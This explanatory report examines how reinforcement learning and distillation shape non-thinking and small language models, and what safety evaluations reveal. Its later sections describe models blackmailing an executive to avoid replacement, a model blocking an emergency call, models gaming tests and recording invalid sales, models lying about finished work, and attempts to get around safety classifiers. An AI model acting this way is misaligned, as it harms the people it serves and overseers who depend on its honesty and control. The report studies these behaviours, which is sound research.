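| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 57.5 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 31.3 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 67.9 |

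The RL stage nearly doubled the score on the 2024 AIME exam and more than doubled it on the 2025 one. The 7B model's score also nearly doubled on AIME 2024, from 23.5 to 44.3. OpenAI reported 36.7% for GPT-4.5 on that exam. The two companies tested under different conditions, but the gap is wide enough to show that "non-reasoning" models were no longer reliably weak at mathematics.

DPO improved coding and chat more than RL did. The LiveCodeBench score rose 14.2 points with DPO and 5.1 with RL. RL raised the IFEval score by 1.5 points, which is not much more than the variation of about 0.9 points that the team measured between repeated runs.

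RL also lowered AlpacaEval by almost 10 points and PopQA by 3.5. In a separate experiment on the Think model, RL on constraints alone had raised IFEval but lowered AlpacaEval, and mixing in the other domains, including judge-scored chat, had prevented the drop in AlpacaEval. The final 32B Instruct model's AlpacaEval score fell even though chat prompts made up more than a quarter of the mixture.

The Think model gained much less from RL on the same exam. The 32B version scored 73.5 on AIME 2024 after SFT, 76.0 after DPO and 76.8 after its first RL run, and a much longer run raised its score to 80.6. RL therefore added at most 4.6 points for the Think model, compared with 32.6 for the model that doesn't think. The Think model had already learned to reason at length by imitation and had less to gain.

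That difference raises the question of what Instruct learned during RL. Its starting weights had been trained to imitate long reasoning, and later training had taught it to answer briefly. Rewarding correct answers might simply have brought some of the longer working back into its visible replies, like the thinking leakage that Zhu and colleagues found in Qwen3's non-thinking mode. Ettinger and colleagues note that MATH and AIME scores rise with answer length, and their limit of 16,000 tokens left plenty of room for longer answers. But they also selected against overly long answers, whereas the leakage experiments used a reward that ignored length. Settling the question would take a second Instruct model, trained with the same RL but without the head start from Think. The test of the head start compared models only after SFT.

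The gain on AIME probably came from the rewards, rather than from RL helping the models recall answers to exam questions they had seen during pretraining. With some other open models, RL improves benchmark scores even when rewards are assigned at random, regardless of whether an answer is right, which suggests that those models had seen the questions. When the Olmo team trained its base model with random rewards, scores stayed flat or fell. The test used the base model, not Instruct, but both learned from the same pretraining text.

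### Learning to use tools

A chat model's RL stage does not have to cover every skill the developer wants. Olmo 3 Instruct learned to call tools by imitation. Its developers added about 228,000 tool-use examples to its SFT data. Some were recorded while OpenAI models worked with real search tools, but most were written by models that also made up the tools' replies. The RL prompts had no category for tool use. On BFCL, which tests whether a model chooses the right function and fills in the right values, the 32B model scored 57 after SFT, 58.6 after DPO and 58.8 after RL.

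Qwen included tool use in its general RL, and Qwen3-32B improved far more on the company's own tool test, but the two tests are too different to compare the methods fairly.

The difference in training matters, though, to someone looking for a predictor-only model. Olmo 3 Instruct doesn't meet the definition because its training rewarded the outcomes of its answers. Qwen3's non-thinking mode doesn't meet it for two reasons, because its training rewarded the outcomes of both answers and actions.

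### How much RL a non-thinking model receives

Olmo 3's Instruct model had 64% more RL prompts than its Think model, but it did not necessarily get more RL training. For the 7B Think model, the developers had the model try each question eight times beforehand and removed those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. They skipped this filter for Instruct, so its larger set may contain many questions that the model always gets right and learns nothing from.

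Answer length has a larger effect on the compute needed. When the team trained the 32B Think model, 20 machines generated answers and 8 updated the weights. In a typical RL run, a step took about 1,000 seconds, including 125 for the update. Think's answers could be up to 32,000 tokens long and averaged more than 10,000.

If Think's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, answering each of its 104,869 prompts once would generate about 1.05 billion tokens. Instruct's answers would have to average about 6,100 tokens to match that total. Its limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens allow this, but it seems unlikely, because just over half of its prompts were general chat or instructions with constraints, and the developers were selecting for brevity. If Instruct's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass through its prompts would generate about a sixth as much text as one pass through Think's.

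OLMo 2 received far less reinforcement learning. Its 7B model wrote at most 100,000 answers during RLVR, each no longer than 2,048 tokens, for a total of at most about 0.2 billion tokens. GRPO needs at least two answers to each question, so one pass through the Think prompts produces more than 2 billion tokens.

RL runs also vary widely in length. After releasing the first 32B Think model, which had 750 steps of RL, the team continued to 2,300 steps to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. The extension took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 4,700 GPU-days, compared with roughly 40,700 for the model's main pretraining run. The extra RL raised the model's scores on IFBench from 47.6 to 68.1 and on AIME 2025 from 72.5 to 78.1, but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 74.2 to 69.1. Performance was still improving when the computing budget ran out.

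The number of tokens is a poor guide to how much RL changed a model. On AIME 2024, Instruct gained about seven times as many points from its RL as Think did, almost certainly from fewer tokens. Judging how much RL shaped a particular non-thinking model would require knowing the amount of training, the kinds of reward and the state of the model when RL began.

Closed developers, including xAI and OpenAI, rarely publish full details of this training, and test scores are not enough to infer them. Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 35.2 on AIME 2024 after SFT and DPO, before any RL of its own. That was about the same as GPT-4.5, which had been through RLHF. Olmo had learned by imitating and comparing the outputs of other models, several of them trained with RL.

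## Small and cheap models: distillation and direct reinforcement learning

Running RL on every model in a product line is expensive, so many developers run it on a few models and then use distillation to train the cheap ones to copy them. A "mini" or "flash" model can therefore behave like an RL-trained model with little or no RL of its own. Other developers run RL directly on the small model, and some do both.

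### Copying answers and copying probabilities

In the simplest kind of distillation, a teacher model answers a large set of prompts and the student learns to imitate the finished answers. This is SFT on text generated by another model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained this way.

The teacher's finished answers leave out a lot of what it computed. After "The train arrives at", for example, the teacher might give 16:25 a probability of 0.9 and 16:15 a probability of 0.1 (counting each time as one token), but a student trained on an answer containing 16:25 doesn't see these probabilities. The student also never practises recovering from its own mistakes. A good teacher seldom makes the mistake of converting 95 minutes to an hour and 25, so its answers rarely show what to write after it.

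On-policy distillation deals with both problems. The student writes the answer, the teacher reads it, and at each position the teacher supplies the probabilities that it would have given to the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap between them is the reverse KL divergence,

KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σ π_S(v) ln(π_S(v) / π_T(v)),

where π_S is the student, π_T is the teacher, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the student gives the two arrival times 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is

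0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

The penalty falls to 0.04 when the student's probabilities reach 0.8 and 0.2. "Reverse" means that the penalty is weighted by the student's probabilities, so it is largest for tokens that the student often writes and the teacher rarely would.

On-policy distillation is closely related to RLHF, whose objective contains the same kind of divergence. Let π₀ be the starting model in RLHF and π* the best model under its objective. If the teacher has reached π*, then

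β × KL(π ‖ π*) = constant − [E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)].

The bracket on the right is the RLHF objective, so a student that moves closer to this teacher improves the objective in proportion, although no reward model scores its answers. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the divergence between a 50/50 student and an 88/12 teacher is 0.43. Multiplying by β gives 0.22, which is also how much RLHF raised the objective.

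The match is only approximate with real teachers, but it explains why *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) can cite an interpretation of the method as KL-constrained RL with a signal at every token.

One version of on-policy distillation runs on RL software. It scores only the token the student wrote, with a reward of ln(π_T/π_S). In the train example, writing 16:25 earns ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 and writing 16:15 earns ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The student writes each half the time, so the average reward is −0.51, which is the negative of the divergence.

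This version can also fail the way RL does. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranks a student's answers by the average reward they received from the teacher's probabilities. With one teacher, answers with higher rewards were more often correct. With Qwen3-4B, they were less often correct, and training amplified a few initially rare faulty answers until the student collapsed. Excluding those answers from training let the student recover. The paper treats the collapse as reward hacking, although the reward measured only similarity to the teacher.

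### Qwen3's small models

The Qwen team used its two largest Qwen3 models as teachers for the six smaller ones. The small models first imitated answers that the teachers had written with and without thinking, which taught them to reason and to switch thinking on and off. They then wrote their own answers in either mode and were trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The non-thinking mode of a small Qwen3 model is therefore a copy of a mode that had already been through RL. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B scored 29.1 on AIME 2024, fairly close to the 31.0 scored by Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many weights.

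The Qwen team also tested whether running RL directly on a small model would have worked better. After the imitation phase, it continued training Qwen3-8B in two ways, using only math and code prompts.

| Measure | After imitation | Then RL | Then on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
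| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours for the added stage | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than RL on every test and used a tenth of the computing time. Qwen also measured the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. RL left this share unchanged at 90.0% for 2024 and 83.3% for 2025, so it had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Distillation raised the share to 93.3% and 86.7%, a gain of only one problem in each 30-problem exam.

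The comparison favours distillation partly because the teacher had already been trained. Qwen's large models had been through both reasoning RL and general RL, and the 1,800 hours don't appear to include any of that. To use this method, a developer needs a strong RL-trained model of its own or access to somebody else's. The experiment supports the claim that distillation can pass on the gains from RL with little additional compute.

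A stronger teacher doesn't always improve its student more. Hong and colleagues distilled different teachers into two small reasoning models, with about 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Teachers of the student's own size that had been through further RL produced substantial gains on AIME, while larger teachers with higher exam scores produced little improvement.

To find out why, the researchers looked at where each teacher's probabilities differed most from the student's. For the RL-trained teachers, the largest differences tended to come at the openings of sentences and at steps that steer the reasoning. For the larger teachers, they came more often in technical content, such as digits and recalled facts. This fits the idea that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, and suggests that distillation can teach this too. The researchers also found that weak students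 did better if they first imitated the teacher's answers, which is the order Qwen used.

### How DeepSeek trained V4

DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to finish both V4 models. According to its technical report on the April 2026 preview (DeepSeek, 2026), post-training largely followed the recipe for the previous model, V3.2. The main change was that on-policy distillation entirely replaced a stage of RL on a mixture of tasks.

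DeepSeek first trained a specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agentic work or instruction following. It applied SFT to the base model with data from that domain, then ran GRPO with rewards suited to it. Where a program could check the answer, the reward came from rules and test cases. For other tasks, DeepSeek wrote rubrics (lists of criteria) and had the model in training grade answers against them. RL improved the model's grading along with its answers, so DeepSeek no longer fitted a separate reward model to human ratings and needed only a small set of human annotations.

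DeepSeek also trained different specialists for V4's three modes, non-thinking, high and max. Each mode had its own context window and its own length penalty, which lowers the reward as an answer gets longer. The max mode had a longer context and a reduced penalty. DeepSeek doesn't give the formula, but suppose the reward for a correct answer were 1 minus 0.0001 per token. A correct answer of 500 tokens would get 0.95 and one of 5,000 tokens would get 0.50, so GRPO would push the model towards the short one. With a penalty ten times smaller, they would get 0.995 and 0.95, and length would hardly matter. Since the non-thinking mode had its own settings, DeepSeek ran RL directly on its answers instead of relying only on RL on long reasoning.

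More than ten teachers then trained a single student. The student wrote its own answers, and training minimised

L = Σ wᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ),

where π is the student, πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is the weight given to it. If all the specialists taught every prompt equally, the student would end up with a compromise. For example, if one specialist gives a token a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and there is only one alternative token, equal weights lead to 0.75. DeepSeek's aim was for the student to learn from whichever specialist suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist on a mathematics problem. The company says that this avoids the loss of performance that often follows when developers average the weights of several models or run RL on mixed tasks, but it gives no figures alongside the claim.

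For on-policy distillation, DeepSeek computed the exact divergence between student and teacher over the whole vocabulary at every position, instead of rewarding single tokens. It found that the single-token estimates were noisy and often made training unstable. Storing all the probabilities would take too much space, with more than 100,000 possible tokens and over ten teachers, so DeepSeek saved each teacher's last internal activations and recalculated the probabilities from them when needed.

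The scores for V4-Flash show how the three modes differ. HMMT is a mathematics competition, Terminal-Bench tests command-line tasks, SWE Multilingual tests software repair in several programming languages, and MCPAtlas tests the use of outside tools.

| Test | Non-thinking | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 40.8 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 55.2 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
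| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 49.1 | 56.6 | 56.9 |
| SWE Multilingual | 69.7 | 70.2 | 73.3 |
| MCPAtlas | 64.0 | 67.4 | 69.0 |

The non-thinking mode did far worse than the other modes on exam questions, where DeepSeek limited it to a context of 8,000 tokens, but nearly as well at repairing software and using tools. In the coding tests, the model could take up to 500 steps and use the result of each to choose the next, so it had less need to work everything out beforehand. One would expect these scores if RL had trained the non-thinking mode for agentic work, but DeepSeek also included agentic data in V4's pretraining, so the scores don't isolate the effect of RL.

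### Whether V4-Flash is a non-RL model

V4-Flash may well be a non-RL model in the narrow sense, which counts only a model's own training. In its last training stage, it learned from its teachers' probabilities, without rewards or programs that checked its answers. But DeepSeek doesn't say which weights it started that stage from. It meets the definition if it started from the base model, with or without SFT, but not if it started from one of the specialists, because GRPO had already changed their weights.

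DeepSeek trained its specialists with GRPO, including those for the non-thinking mode, and then trained V4-Flash to reproduce their probabilities. A student that copied them perfectly would behave exactly as the RL-trained specialists do. Anyone who avoids RL because of how it changes a model's behaviour has the same reason to avoid V4-Flash.

The narrow definition also depends on a technical choice that makes little difference to the result. If DeepSeek had rewarded single tokens, the student would have generated its own answers, received scores for them and become more likely to generate the high-scoring ones, which is the definition of RL. Its training target would have been the same.

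The published recipe for DeepSeek's V4-Flash may no longer apply. DeepSeek did not explain how the post-training of the July 2026 version differed from the preview's, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. On an index of nine tests from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, the new version scored 50 at its max setting, compared with 40 for the April preview and 44 for the much larger V4-Pro. The size and architecture hadn't changed, so post-training can make a large difference to a small model. The improvement could have come from better distillation, more RL, or both.

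### What passes from teacher to student besides skill

Developers use distillation to pass on skills, but a teacher's outputs also reflect its preferences and faults. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest with SFT. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

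Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In that case, training the student on any text the teacher wrote tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved.

Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how robust this is. Nief and colleagues trained their students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The effect depended heavily on the size of the correction, called its rank, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but the figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the default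 instructions that the model had seen during training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds the effect only under low-rank training. It proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in its activations that pushes it towards the teacher's trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect even when they trained all the weights. It also appeared between models with different starting weights, though it was usually much weaker. They used very small base models, mostly with 160 million weights, and compared students of a biased teacher with control students. When teacher and student were copies of one model, 97% of the students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two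 had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining text in different orders, 19% of students passed that test, and the median rise among them was 0.8 points.

Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation. The student continued ordinary documents, the researchers removed any text that mentioned the animal, and the teacher supplied only probabilities. The preference still passed to the student, with less training than when they used lists of numbers. This was partly because the biased teacher gave words for its animal a higher probability even where the text was about something else, and the student copied those probabilities. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out the animal names greatly reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

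In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful behaviour passes from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless fondness for bears. They fine-tuned teachers on bad advice in a single area, such as medicine or sport, and then used harmless prompts to distil them into well-behaved copies of the same original model. Another language model judged how often each student's answers were coherent but harmful. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B.

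| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3% |
| Student, SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 67.2% |
| Student, full probabilities on the teacher's answers | 71.5% |

With on-policy distillation, the student picked up more of the bad behaviour than with SFT, even though it never trained on text written by the teacher. This is possibly because the original model occasionally gave harmful answers and distillation reinforced them. To test this, the researchers removed harmful answers while training another model, Qwen3-14B. They discarded 15 to 20% of its answers, but the model ended up just as misaligned.

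The subject of the prompts mattered more. When the researchers used mathematics problems instead of general questions, the Llama students gave harmful answers only about 25% of the time under both SFT and on-policy distillation, despite training on about six times as many examples. Distillation from a well-behaved teacher also brought misaligned students back close to the original model's level.

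These students were copies of the teacher's original model, and the researchers trained them with LoRA. Subliminal learning is strongest under these two conditions. However, the prompts were ordinary questions, so much of the effect may be imitation rather than a hidden signal.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studies models that act through tools. Students distilled from an unsafe teacher on filtered data chose destructive actions more often when their instructions were ambiguous. The rate rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and was 20 points above a control in another, where the tool calls were actually executed. The students still largely obeyed explicit prohibitions, and results varied a lot between training runs. Searching the data for suspicious words didn't prevent the transfer.

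None of this directly shows that traits from RL pass through distillation. Nief and colleagues gave their teachers a trait with a prompt, and Tang, Askin and their colleagues used fine-tuning on text. But a student learns only from its teacher's outputs, which don't show whether a tendency came from RL or imitation. If RL made DeepSeek's specialists more goal-directed, the student would probably pick up at least some of that, especially if it started from the same base model. A direct test would distil versions of one teacher from before and after RL into identical students and compare their behaviour.

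### Direct reinforcement learning on fast models

Some developers run RL on the fast model itself, often to teach it to use tools. xAI sells Grok 4.1 Fast in a reasoning and a non-reasoning variant. Microsoft's model catalogue entry *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* states that post-training "emphasized reinforcement learning for tool-calling", along with speed, alignment and fewer hallucinations. It also lists RL for policy adherence among the safety measures.

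The entry is for the reasoning variant, but parts of it seem to have been written for the non-reasoning one. For example, it recommends the model for instant responses and advises customers to switch to the reasoning variant for deeper analysis. The description of the training therefore probably covers both variants, though Microsoft doesn't say so. xAI supplied no information about the architecture or the training time. It's also unclear whether the RL included answers written without thinking, or whether a larger Grok model served as a teacher.

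Cursor, which makes a programming editor, was more open about its method. It introduced its first Composer model in October 2025 as a fast coding model trained with RL in software environments, where the model could edit files and run commands. It did not name the base model at the time.

Google has used both methods in its Flash models. It said in 2024 that it distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in 2025 that it used RL to train the thinking in the Gemini 2.5 family, which includes a Flash model. The 2025 statement covers the whole family and doesn't specify how much RL each size received, or how much the smaller models learned from the larger ones. Product results don't help much either. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, finished tasks in about half the time its predecessor took, with the same score on the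 Artificial Analysis index. Google could have achieved that with distillation, RL that penalised long answers, or faster serving.

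## What tests of behaviour can and cannot show

When developers don't disclose how they trained a model, outsiders can still test how it behaves. People who expect RL to make a model more goal-directed would predict that a model trained without it cheats, deceives and resists replacement less. If non-thinking models behaved that way, it might suggest that RL had hardly affected them, but whether a test can support that conclusion depends on what it compares.

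### Three kinds of comparison

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | What a difference in behaviour tells the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different products, such as GPT-4o and o3 | Only the test | Thinking, the amount and kind of RL, size, training data | The products behave differently, for unknown reasons |
| One set of weights with thinking on and off | All training, including RL | Whether the model thinks before it acts | Thinking affects the behaviour |
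| Successive checkpoints of one training run (base, SFT, DPO, RL) | Size, pretraining and all earlier stages | One stage of training | That stage affected the behaviour |

Comparing products is the easiest of these, but it can't isolate the cause of a difference in behaviour. If o3 misbehaves less than GPT-4o, the cause could be its RL on checkable tasks, its thinking, its safety training or a difference in the data.

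Testing a model with thinking on and off isolates the effect of thinking, but it misses any effect that RL had on both modes, because they share all their training. Suppose RL raised a model's rate of cheating from 5% to 15% in each mode. Someone testing only the finished model would measure 15% in both modes and would not see that RL had tripled the rate.

Only comparing checkpoints can isolate the effect of one stage of training. Blank and colleagues did this with Olmo 3 and found that its sycophancy rose during DPO but not during RL. Even such a result applies only to one RL run, with its own prompts, rewards and limits on answer length. A run with different rewards could have a different effect.

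### The OpenAI and Anthropic cross-evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Anthropic's hybrid models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters that operate outside its models, so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

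*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which a version of Claude played the user and made up the setting in long conversations with each model. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, about 1,000 of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often went along with plainly harmful requests. In one conversation, a simulated financial firm wanted higher fees from a 68-year-old retired widow who was worried about volatility. GPT-4.1 proposed moving 55% of her money into equities, including crypto and funds with threefold leverage, which would raise her fees from about 1% a year to around 3%. The reasoning model o3 resisted misuse better than either GPT model, and on most of the tests it did about as well as Anthropic's own models or better.

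OpenAI (2025) listed the "relative strength of reasoning models" among the lessons of the exercise, and VentureBeat headed part of its report "Reasoning models hold on to alignment". Neither phrase mentions RL, but "reasoning model" had come to mean a model that had been through large-scale RLVR. A reader could easily conclude that RLVR makes models better behaved, the opposite of what its critics expect.

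The comparison supports a narrower claim, that o3 was harder to misuse than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in these simulations, but it doesn't show why. OpenAI may have given o3 different safety training, or thinking may have helped it notice what the user was after. The results for o4-mini, another reasoning model, are mixed. Bowman and colleagues describe it as at least as well aligned overall as their own models, but in the long conversations they group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures. In a separate experiment with a different auditing agent, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

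The test conditions also differed between models. Claude ran without extended thinking in the long conversations, so differences in behaviour between Claude and o3 could come from thinking, training or both. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude; GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in formatting tool calls in about 6% of conversations. For reasons like these, Bowman and colleagues chose not to prioritise precise comparisons between the two companies' models.

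Critics of RL expect it to make a model pursue aims of its own, which is also a different problem from helping a user do harm. OpenAI's half came closer to testing that. The company worked with the evaluation group Apollo Research to build 13 scenarios that tempt a model to break a rule and then lie about it. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then faces a situation where the tool would give a much better result. In another, it gets an impossible programming task and can falsely report that it has finished.

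OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and averaged the scheming rates across scenarios. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest averages. Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off, and o4-mini did similarly poorly. OpenAI found no consistent difference in alignment between reasoning and non-reasoning models. It also warned that a few scenarios can dominate an average. A model that schemed in every run of one scenario and never in the other 12 would have the same 7.7% average as a model that schemed in 7.7% of runs in every scenario.

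Another bias is that the designers developed nearly all of the scenarios by looking for situations in which OpenAI's smaller reasoning models misbehaved. A scenario that led GPT-4o to misbehave but not a small reasoning model would probably have been left out, so the tests may understate how often non-reasoning models scheme.

### The blackmail scenarios

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would act against the company they worked for. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to the company's email learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. It can try to save itself by threatening to expose him. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, and Willison reproduces the blackmail rates for five of them.

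| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

GPT-4.1 doesn't write thinking tokens, yet it blackmailed the executive about as often as DeepSeek-R1, which went through large-scale RLVR. According to Bowman and colleagues, who reproduce some of the study's results, each data point comes from 100 samples. A rate near 80% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the one-point difference is too small to be meaningful. This behaviour evidently doesn't require thinking tokens or a long RLVR stage.

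OpenAI routinely used RLHF on its GPT models, including GPT-4.5, so GPT-4.1 doesn't show how a model behaves without RL. In a more extreme scenario, most models caused a manager's death by blocking an emergency call. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5 justified this choice as protecting "American interests". So a non-reasoning model could still give a goal as its reason for a lethal action.

OpenAI's reasoning models blackmailed far less often than GPT-4.1, with o3 doing so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, compared with 80% for GPT-4.1. This difference cannot be confidently attributed to reasoning RL, because Anthropic had to modify the scenario for o3 and o4-mini, and Bowman and colleagues say the results are not directly comparable. They also note that models which avoided blackmail often took some other misaligned action. They regard the scenarios as proof that models will behave this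 way under certain prompts, not as a measure of how misaligned one model is relative to another.

A high rate could also come from pretraining. The scenario includes a threat, a secret and a deadline, as many thrillers do, so a model that has learned to continue text might well continue this one with blackmail, even without training on outcomes. A base model given the same story would be a useful control, but the five models in the chart are all post-trained chat products.

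Some indirect evidence suggests that text alone can change the behaviour. Claw Times, a small news site, reports that Anthropic trained Claude on documents about its character and values and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably, none of which involved blackmail. Together with a set of examples of difficult advice, this material cut the blackmail rate in early experiments from 65% to 19%. After further training, newer Claude models scored perfectly on the blackmail tests and two related ones. This second-hand account doesn't specify the training method. If it is right, the type of training material matters a good deal, whether or not the developer used RL.

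The same report suggests that a test can stop revealing a problem when the developer trains the model on something similar to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on blackmail after Anthropic trained it on artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar scenarios much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did.

### The same model with thinking on and off

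*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested some models at several levels of reasoning, including none. Specification gaming means getting a high score by doing something the designers or users didn't intend. The researchers built eight settings where a model could do this. In a sales setting, for example, the model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In two coding settings, one test expects a wrong output, so a program can pass every test only if it is written to fit the mistake. In a data-entry setting, one task description is missing, and the model can satisfy a loose automatic check by making up an answer.

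All six models in the effort experiment gamed the settings more often at high effort than at low, though for three of them the error bars overlapped. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude models, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. With reasoning turned off, each Claude model gamed the settings at its highest rate, or tied for it. So gaming didn't rise steadily with reasoning, and turning reasoning off didn't reduce it in the Claude models.

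Claude Opus 4 was also in OpenAI's scheming tests, where it behaved better with reasoning off. The weights are the same in both cases, so the effect of reasoning depends on the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced gaming in at least one setting for every model, but that in the same setting it could reduce gaming in one model and increase it in another. For example, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

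Few headline figures from developers compare a model's behaviour with thinking on and off. The card for Grok 4.1 does give such figures, and with thinking off the model was slightly more sycophantic but carried out fewer harmful tasks with tools. Anthropic often groups its headline figures in other ways. For example, *Reward Hacking*, a personal summary of Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates at which models cheated on impossible tasks with and without a prompt discouraging cheating.

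| Model and task | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The prompt nearly halved the rate for Mythos Preview on coding, but Opus 4.6 had a higher rate with the prompt on computer-use tasks. If a prompt's wording can change a rate this much, an outsider comparing one model's thinking mode with another's non-thinking mode needs to know that the prompts were the same.

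Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of real use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic says these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at some independent goal. Real use gives more realistic evidence than an invented scenario, but a single rate for all monitored completions doesn't show what thinking contributed.

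### Before and after reasoning RL

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of RL. They compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first some form of reasoning training. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of Olmo 3 32B Think, one from after SFT and the other the finished model.

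In every pair, the model gamed more often after reasoning training. The relative increase was 32% for Olmo, 56% for DeepSeek, and larger for the other two pairs, reaching 170%. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding ones. A rise of 301% would take a rate of 5% to about 20%. The researchers suggest that gaming rose most in the coding settings because developers use many coding tasks in reasoning RL. The models may have learned to game such tasks during training, or they may have generalised from honest attempts.

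*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, offers a possible mechanism. Under RLVR, a model that gives up on a question gets a reward of 0, while a model that guesses an answer and checks whether it fits gets 1 if the guess is right. Training makes guessing more likely because a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model derived it or guessed it. The paper presents this as a conjecture, without claiming causality, and suggests a controlled training experiment as the next step.

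This is the best evidence here that large-scale RLVR increases an unwanted behaviour, but it has several weaknesses:

- The earlier model in a pair had often been through some RL already. What Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call "pre-RL" means before reasoning RL, so the results don't reveal how a model with no RL would behave.
- Some of the earlier models couldn't do the more complicated tasks. In the data-entry setting, a model that makes no progress has no chance to cheat, and its low rate reflects a lack of ability.
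- The Olmo pair skips a checkpoint. The finished model had been through both DPO and RL since the earlier one, so the 32% increase can't be assigned to either. The earlier model had also learned by imitating RL-trained reasoning models.
- Two of the eight settings use a one-sided measure. In the customer-service setting, a model should always give customers a link for rating it. The score is how much more often the model withholds the link from an angry customer than from a friendly one, with negative differences counted as zero. A model with no such tendency will sometimes score above zero by chance and can never score below it.

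The last weakness affects both members of a pair, so it is more likely to distort low rates than to create the whole increase.

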